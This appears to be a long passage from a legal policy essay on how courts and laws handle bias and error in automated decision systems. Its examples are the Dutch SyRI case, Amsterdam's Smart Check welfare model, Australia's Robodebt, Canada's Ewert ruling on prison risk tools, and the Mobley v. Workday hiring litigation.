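Under Article 8, the government has to justify an interference once the claimant has shown one, so gaps in the evidence counted against the state in the Hague case. Secrecy also counted against the public body six months later in *Bridges*, although there the supplier had withheld the information.

The Dutch ruling requires more than the equality duty does. South Wales Police could have met that duty by investigating its software properly, but the Dutch government would have lost even if it had privately satisfied itself that SyRI was fair, because nobody else could verify it. The judges left one way to keep a model secret, since they objected to the lack of insight into SyRI "or at least" to the lack of legal safeguards that would make up for it. Regular inspection by an independent body might be such a safeguard, and it would also address the concern that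 fraudsters could learn the rules.

The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anybody. The claimants, supported by the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, argued that the system stigmatised poor districts. If officials investigate one neighbourhood more than others, they will find more irregularities there, and its reputation will get worse. The judges accepted that SyRI might make links based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigrant background, and that nobody could tell whether the safeguards dealt with this risk. But they said that using the system only in problem districts did not necessarily breach Article 8. A claim for indirect discrimination would probably have failed, because such a claim requires figures for each group and the claimants had none.

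The remedy was broad but did little for the people SyRI had scored. The judges declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the four remaining organisations and everyone whose interests they represent. Privacy First acts for all citizens of the Netherlands, so this covered almost everyone. But the judges refused to order the state to disclose the models, because the claimants could ask for them in a separate administrative procedure. They also refused to order the state to destroy the data. People in the five districts did not learn from the case whether SyRI had treated them fairly.

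The government remained free to pass a new law with better safeguards. The judges said that using risk profiles was not unlawful in itself, and they left in force agencies' general power to share data for fighting fraud.

### An open model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. With the help of a risk-profiling algorithm, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to avoid anything similar, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

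When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

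The data scientists chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that shows how much each item of information adds to a score. It used 15 items, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The data scientists left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

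The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems. Investigators had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider group, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the judgement was subjective, so the model could learn any prejudice in past decisions.

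The city consulted Deloitte, its own data protection officer and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council asked the city to drop the project because it thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers responded by removing some variables, including age, but went ahead.

### Four ways to count wrongful flags

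Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

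How large the bias looks depends on how one counts. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people whose applications were in order (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
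| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice made the problem look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, but 1.7 times as likely among people who had done nothing wrong, which is the figure an honest applicant would care more about.

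To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same false positive share, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew.

An invented example shows how that happens. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 100 applications contain errors, and in group B, 200 do.

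| | Group A | Group B before correction | Group B after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| False positive share | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Share of errors found | 50% | 50% | 35% |

At first, half the flags in each group are wrong, but the model wrongly flags twice as many people in group B. The city then requires a higher score to flag anyone in group B. This removes the weakest cases and makes the false positive shares equal. However, the remaining flags in group B are now right more often than those in group A, and the model misses more of the errors in group B. Reweighting can have the same effect as moving the threshold, though less directly.

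Even skilled developers cannot remove the conflict completely. The share of a group that a model wrongly flags equals the share it flags multiplied by the false discovery rate. It also equals the share of honest people in the group multiplied by the false positive rate. If one group has more honest people than another, the share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate cannot all be the same for both groups, unless the model never wrongly flags anyone. However, a model that becomes more accurate can narrow the gaps in the false positive rate and the false discovery rate together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another.

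According to the city's data above, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing worth investigating. But those percentages depend on the investigators' judgement. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between the groups, and part of the conflict, isn't real.

Correcting bias on one characteristic can also worsen bias on another. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

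None of these measures settles whether a system discriminates in law, a point Weerts (2026) makes in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Some of the measures overlap with the legal test, but a judge also weighs the aim, the alternatives, what happens to people after the system selects them and whether they can object effectively. An outcome standard that named a single measure would be easier to check than the legal test, but as the example shows, an agency could meet it by moving the unfairness somewhere else.

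### What happened in the pilot

By early 2023 the corrected model appeared to outperform the caseworkers, with internal tests showing a 20% improvement in accuracy. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still included this claim after an update in September 2025, although by then it listed the model as out of use.

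In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking out applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The city's evaluation was more favorable to the model. According to the project's page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The page gives no figures, so Lighthouse Reports has the better evidence on performance. The city may still have been right to call the bias analysis inconclusive. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men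 (both figures are invented), a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

Nobody has established why the model behaved differently. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because faulty applications were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Suppose a model catches 60% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 applications are faulty, it flags 300 rightly and 100 wrongly, so a quarter of its flags are wrong. If only 50 are faulty, the same model flags 30 rightly and 190 wrongly, so 86% of its flags are wrong.

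A higher threshold could have fixed this, but it would not explain why the bias changed direction. The correction may have been fitted too closely to the old cases. The data scientists chose weights that cancelled the gap between nationalities in one set of applications. If that gap was smaller among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would overcorrect and produce a gap in the other direction. Small numbers may also explain part of the reversal.

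A test before release measures a model on particular people at a particular threshold, and a correction based on that test may not hold for other people or thresholds. Smart Check would probably have satisfied a law that only required testing and documentation in advance, since the city did more of both than most public bodies do. Officials found the problem only because they kept measuring errors by group after the model went live. A duty to keep measuring, and a rule on what must happen when the results are bad, would matter as much as a duty to test beforehand.

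Such a duty can be met without exposing anyone's personal data. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote its own tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A court-appointed expert could use the same method and supervise the runs. This would have given the judges in the SyRI case something to verify without making the model public.

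### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

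The alderman required the city to be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. This puts the burden of doubt on the government, as the judges in The Hague had done, but it is a much harder test to pass. A pilot of 1,600 applications cannot prove that there is no gap between groups, and neither can a much larger one. No court would require certainty under section 19 or Article 8, which let a government justify some disadvantage if its reasons are good enough.

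The city did not apply the same test to its caseworkers. It returned applications to them, even though its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the model, thinks the city should instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

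## Laws that require a correct result: Australian debts and Canadian risk scores

Amsterdam's Smart Check only picked out welfare applications for an investigator to examine. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, told people how much money they owed. Its mistakes were easier to prove, because the law defines when a debt exists and old payslips can show whether one does. In Canada, the prisoner Jeffrey Ewert challenged tests that staff used to predict whether he would reoffend, and nobody can check such a prediction from one person's case.

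Neither system was machine learning. Robodebt relied on division and multiplication, and the Canadian tests were psychological and statistical scoring tools.

### How averaging invented a debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and since July 2010 the income tests have applied one fortnight at a time. The tax office's figures usually covered much longer periods. Robodebt spread a person's pay evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person to ask for an explanation. If the explanation was missing or inadequate, the department treated the average as the person's real income and demanded repayment.

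Deanna Amato worked at a café and received Austudy, a benefit for students, from April 2012. The figures below come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) in her case.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay from the café, July 2011 to June 2012 | $24,811 |
| Divided by 366 days | $67.79 a day |
| Multiplied by 14 | $949.05 a fortnight |
| Debt, if she earned that much in every fortnight from 21 March to 26 June 2012 | $2,924.28 |
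| Overpayment according to her employer's and bank's records | $1.48 |

The year's pay included almost nine months before her claim, when her earnings did not affect any benefit. Students were especially likely to have this problem because the tax year and academic year do not coincide, as an expert who reported to the later public inquiry explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

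The alleged debt was larger than the $2,882.20 of Austudy that Amato had received for the period, because the department had included a fortnight for which it had paid her nothing. When officials later used her real earnings, they found they had underpaid her by $482.83 in that fortnight and by $3.81 in another.

Averaging can also make it look as if the department underpaid someone. But staff continued with a case only if the average produced a debt of more than $50, so they did not pursue those errors.

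A compliance officer made the decision about Amato. The officer searched her file, left her two phone messages and raised the debt less than an hour after the second. The department had instructed officers to treat the average as "sufficiently accurate" if they could not get an explanation. A human check of this kind could not catch the error, because the officer was following the same faulty rule as the software.

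### Either the debt exists or it does not

Under section 1223 of Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person owes a debt if they received a payment to which they were not entitled. This is an outcome standard because there is no debt if the person's earnings do not show an overpayment, even if the department acted in good faith, tested its system and completed its paperwork.

Checking the result did not require access to the software. Amato sued in June 2019, and on 9 July the department used its legal powers to request records from the café and her bank. Both replied within two weeks, and on 21 August the department cancelled the debt and waived the remaining $1.48. The department could have requested these records before it took $1,709.87 from her tax refund the previous year.

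The standard is less useful if the person has to disprove the debt. Robodebt's letters asked people to explain pay from years earlier, and many struggled to find the payslips. Amato never received her letters, because the department sent them to an address she had left in 2014. She learned of the debt from her accountant in January 2019.

The court stated in its orders in her case that the information the department had could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed the debt. The orders did not depend on the fact that she owed almost nothing. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judgment approving the settlement of a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected), Justice Murphy made a similar declaration for the whole group. Averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt, but officials could use an average if they had other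 evidence that the person's earnings were steady.

An outcome standard can also help the government. In the class action, its lawyers argued that it could keep money from people it had in fact overpaid, even though it had calculated their debts unlawfully. The parties settled before a judge decided the point. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class received nothing from the settlement, mostly because officials had worked out their debts from payslips and bank statements.

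### Why it took until 2019

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, later found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* describes legal advice from 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. That same year, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from staff's manual calculations. The summary does not give the size of the differences, so some may have been small, but a method that so rarely matched the manual calculation could not show what anybody owed.

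The department then removed the references to averaging from its proposal, which told Cabinet that the way officials assessed income would not change.

People could challenge these debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, and many won. By the end of May 2017, about 29 tribunal decisions had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. Pro Bono Australia cites a Guardian count of 76 cases, in addition to the best-known ones, in which the tribunal set debts aside and the government did not appeal.

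The government benefited from losing cases without publicity. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the inquiry's findings on the 2017 rulings of Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. The department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in them and kept averaging incomes. If it had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, the cases would have become public. Each ruling cancelled only the winner's debt, and the department kept sending letters to other people.

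Amato's case could have ended the same way, since the department had cancelled her debt and repaid her by late August 2019. A government that withdraws a disputed debt can often argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Her case continued, and Victoria Legal Aid represented her. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the government conceded by letter on a Monday, the week before the hearing was due. The court made orders by consent on Wednesday 27 November. Carney (2019) pointed out that legal experts had explained the flaw three years earlier.

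The concession ended the argument over whether averaging was lawful, but no judge ruled on the question after a contested hearing. Justice Murphy wrote in 2021 that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing them.

### Refunds, and compensation for the rest of the harm

Robodebt raised at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, and the government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it began refunding the money and cancelling the debts. The 2021 settlement added $112 million, roughly like interest on the money the government had held.

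People could recover their money without proving fault, but compensation for distress was harder to get. Justice Murphy thought the negligence claims were weak. He also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose "a stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report made that explanation much harder to accept. The commission described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and said the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it in early 2017. It also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why officials no longer said the law had to change. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

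The inquiry released thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used these documents to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knows that conduct is unlawful, or recklessly ignores the possibility, and knows or does not care that it will harm someone. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach set aside the first settlement's orders and approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, worth up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. Of the additional amount, $475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs.

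People who repaid money they did not owe can claim a fixed $1,750, and some others can claim $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Relatives who became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt contributed to can also claim. People who were frightened by a letter from the department still get nothing if it then calculated their debts from their own payslips.

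According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered, and the scheme had cost the government over $2.4 billion. That total matches the withdrawn debts plus the two settlements, so it seems to include about $1 billion that the government never collected. The judge expected all the fixed payments to go out by February 2027, while the date in AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* was the end of 2026. Parliament passed a bill to protect the payments in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The company that funded the second round of litigation was awarded $35 million and has appealed over its share, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

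One of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations was that the government consider new laws on automated decisions, under which agencies would publish their algorithms for experts to examine. Publication might have exposed Robodebt sooner, but the tribunal had understood the method well enough to reject it without seeing any code. The Commission also recommended that agencies track important tribunal rulings and that the tribunal's successor publish them, and these recommendations deal more directly with what went wrong.

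### Ewert and the duty to take "all reasonable steps"

Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. He objected to five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada, the federal prison service, used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. According to the Supreme Court of Canada (2018), he complained that researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people and that nobody had confirmed they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

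Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". This duty is mixed because it requires reasonable steps towards a result, accurate information.

The prison service argued that the section covered basic facts about a prisoner, not test results. Seven of the nine judges disagreed, because the Act refers to "any information" and staff relied on the scores to make decisions. The two dissenting judges read the section as a rule about keeping accurate files, so the service could comply by recording a score correctly even if the score was meaningless.

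The majority then had to decide whether the service had done enough. Ewert had first complained almost two decades earlier. As the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada* recounts, the service admitted concerns and promised to get an independent opinion, but never did. It closed his complaint in 2005, saying it would review its tools. In 2007 a judge and an appeal court relied on that promised review when they dismissed an earlier case of his, but the service never completed the research.

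The majority found that the service had breached its duty because it knew of serious doubts about the tools and kept using them without investigating. It did not find that the tools were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners. South Wales Police later lost *Bridges* for a similar reason, having failed to check its software for bias. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), the authorities must show that such tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners.

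### Why the constitutional claims failed

Ewert also relied on Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Section 7 protects life, liberty and security of the person, and section 15 guarantees equality. The trial judge had found breaches of both section 7 and the prison statute, and an appeal court overturned both findings, as Law Times reported. The Supreme Court restored only the finding under the statute.

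Under section 7, Ewert argued that relying on the tools was arbitrary, so he had to show that this reliance had no rational connection to the government's aim of protecting the public. Doubt about the tools' accuracy was not enough, because a tool can be less accurate for one group and still be better than guessing. Under section 15, he needed evidence that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment, but the trial judge had made no such finding.

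The missing research therefore helped Ewert's claim under the statute but hurt his claims under the Charter. The statute required the service to investigate, so the lack of research was itself the breach. The Charter claims depended on the tools' effects, which nobody had measured.

### What the declaration changed

The trial judge had temporarily barred the service from using the tools' results on Ewert, but the ban was overturned on appeal. The Supreme Court issued only a declaration that the service had broken section 24(1). It did not cancel past decisions about Ewert, ban the tools or set a deadline for research.

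On the day of the ruling, rdnewsNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018) reported that the service would effectively have to review the tools or stop using them. That is a fair reading of the judges' reasons, but the ruling left the service to organise research it had already promised and failed to complete. If the service delayed again, Ewert or another prisoner would have to return to court.

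Parliament amended the same Act in 2019. Prison staff must now consider the history and culture of Indigenous offenders when making decisions about them. They may use these factors in assessing risk only if the factors could lower the level of risk. The amendment may help some prisoners, but it does not require anyone to check whether a test works.

### Checking a debt and checking a prediction

Anyone with Amato's payslips could check her debt, but a prisoner cannot prove a risk score wrong with evidence about himself. If a test gives him a 30% chance of reoffending and he never does, the test may still be right, since a 30% score implies that most people who receive it will not reoffend.

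Researchers would have to follow a group of Indigenous prisoners after release and compare the predictions with what happened. The size of the group matters a great deal, as these invented figures for a test that predicts 30% show.

| Prisoners followed | Number who reoffended | How often chance alone would produce a result this low if the test were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 (20%) | About one time in six |
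| 200 | 40 (20%) | About one time in 1,000 |

The small study could not settle the question, and the larger one might take years to complete. Prisoners with the highest scores may also stay in prison longest, so a study of released prisoners would include too few of them. Reconviction figures depend partly on whom the police watch and arrest, so they could make a biased test look accurate.

Only the prison service had the records for such a study. If Parliament had simply required accurate scores, Ewert would have had to prove that his were wrong without access to the evidence he needed. The duty to take reasonable steps made the service responsible for the research, but Ewert left court without learning whether his scores were right.

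## Discrimination by private AI tools in the United States

When an American job applicant suspects that software screened him out, the employer has the applications, a supplier has the software, and perhaps nobody recorded the applicants' ages. The evidence is more scattered than in Jeffrey Ewert's case, where the Canadian prison service held the records that could have shown whether its tests worked for him. Three American laws have approached such discrimination differently. Federal disparate impact law sets a standard for outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit but no particular result. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state repealed it before it took effect.

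### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact is the closest American equivalent of Britain's indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and as the law firm Franczek explains, Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Title VII prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

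The claimant must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, she may treat the whole process as one practice, which helps when a model's inputs interact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, she can still win by showing that another practice would have met the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refused to adopt it. Under Britain's section 19, the proportionality test covers both the reason for a practice and the alternatives to it.

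The usual measure of disparity is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

If an employer's software selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants (30%) and 66 of 300 Black applicants (22%) for interview, the ratio of the two rates is 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. If it selected 75 Black applicants (25%), the ratio would be 0.83, which passes. DWP's cut-offs for a "notable" gap in its fraud model, 0.80 and 1.25, are the same threshold and its inverse.

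The rule works badly when there are very few or very many applicants. If the other group's rate is 30% and two of 10 Black applicants get through, the ratio of 0.67 fails, but chance could easily explain it. If 10,000 people from each group apply and the rates are 30% and 25.5%, the ratio of 0.85 passes, although 450 fewer Black applicants get interviews and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The guidelines therefore let agencies consider statistical significance as well. Small gaps can also add up to a large one over several stages of hiring. If a group passes each of three stages at 85% of the other group's rate, it gets jobs at 61% of that group's rate.

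Claims about age follow the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which is easier on employers. An employer can defend a practice by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the claimant cannot win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. These rules matter because the age claims in the largest American case on hiring software have advanced furthest.

### Suing the company that sells the software

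In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with Workday's customers and was rejected every time, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340 Dayton, 2026), which draws on Reuters' coverage. Some plaintiffs received rejections within hours. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race.

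A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. A Workday witness testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through its software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or one for about every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, someone who applied 100 times would have about a one in 2,700 chance of getting no offer. But if about 3.6 million people had each sent 100 of those applications, about 1,300 of them would have received no offer by chance. Mobley therefore needs a comparison between groups, as the Home Office staff had in *Essop*.

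Federal discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case against Workday in San Francisco, dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She also held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she accepted that it could be an agent, since its customers had allegedly delegated to its software the task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She repeated this reasoning in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), writing that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than mechanically applying employers' criteria. A filter that removes everyone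 without a nursing licence would probably not make its supplier an agent, because the employer chose the criterion.

In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's employment law go ahead. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct. She also accepted that California law could apply to rejected applicants from other states, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. If this reading survives, a supplier cannot avoid an outcome standard by arguing that responsibility lies with the employer that bought its product.

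### The age-discrimination group

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. This is a collective action, which people must opt in to, unlike a class action, which normally includes everyone who does not opt out. At this first stage he only had to make a plausible case that a single policy affected the members.

Workday objected that employers use its tools in different ways, that applicants have different qualifications, and that the group might number hundreds of millions. Lin replied that the central question, whether the recommendations put people over 40 at a disadvantage, was the same for all of them. She also rejected the alleged scale of the discrimination as a reason not to tell people about the case. The certification was preliminary and only led to notices being sent. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

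In January 2026 Workday challenged the age claim itself, arguing that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. The trade publication HR Dive reports that a judge in Lin's district had decided the opposite in 2017, and that Workday thought a later Supreme Court ruling had undermined that decision. Lin let the claim continue, and in July she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. After years of litigation, an appeals court could still rule that applicants cannot bring such claims.

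### What the disclosure of evidence has yielded

Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected them. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the company had run the tests to get legal advice, and it had not sent the data to any regulator. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, the plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up its privilege by telling customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias. Beeler disagreed, so a company can tell customers that it tests for bias and still keep the results secret. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend putting lawyers in charge of such testing. Workday did have to hand over the historical data it had used in the tests, according to PYMNTS's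 summary of an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright.

The plaintiffs also wanted the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. Under Workday's contracts, the customers own those records (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so Beeler held that Workday did not control them and could not be made to produce them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work this out together.

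She did order Workday to disclose the reports on its own staff that it files with the government, because it uses the same tools to hire. The reports break staff down by race and sex but not age, and they do not cover rejected applicants.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes how Workday used these gaps. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age group, and opposed the plaintiffs' September request for class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. It said that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and had given no opinion on causation. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who had joined. Both motions are due to be heard on 9 March 2027.

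Workday's point about scoring is serious, because the group includes only people whom the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and customers can switch those features off. Workday also argued, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs reported the same experience, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts would look alike even if the software were badly biased. It would be more useful to compare the outcomes of all applicants, old and young, at employers with and without the feature.

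As under section 19, neither Workday nor an employer has to justify a score until the applicants have figures that show a disparity. An expert could perhaps estimate applicants' ages from their graduation dates, but would need access to the applications.

### The federal government withdraws

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had backed Mobley's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). It has since stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law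 Program notes that it also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use the disparate-impact standard.

In September 2025 the EEOC ordered its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation. One concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, who said that delivery quotas left no time for toilet breaks and that this was worse for women. She sued the EEOC for dropping her case. That November a judge dismissed the suit because she had no standing to challenge how an agency uses its investigators, and suggested that she sue Amazon instead.

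A Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 concluded that disparate-impact liability conflicts with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The concern is that employers who fear a bad ratio of selection rates will choose people by race to improve it. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy, adopted this reasoning in July when it dropped the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules, describing them as encouraging "race-conscious decision-making". The Justice Department also proposed a narrower reading of the statute. According to Employment Law Worldview, a law-firm blog, this reading would broaden the business necessity defence and require claimants to name a workable alternative in order to bring a claim.

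In a response summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal equal employment agencies argue that the Supreme Court has applied the ban on disparate impact alongside the ban on intentional discrimination for decades. They say the department relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a firefighters' promotion exam, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two bans. They also object to the department's view that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", which would leave only those with "no plausible job-relatedness" open to challenge.

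The worry about sorting people by race has some basis, since Amsterdam's data scientists did something similar when they reweighted Smart Check's training data by nationality. But since 1991 Title VII has banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, and an employer can reduce a disparity in other ways, such as dropping an input that adds little to accuracy. The constitutional argument also applies poorly to the age claim in *Mobley*, because the Constitution restricts government distinctions by race much more strictly than those by age.

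The proposed presumption would matter most for AI, because applicants who had proved a disparity would also have to show that the scores of a model they cannot inspect are unrelated to the job.

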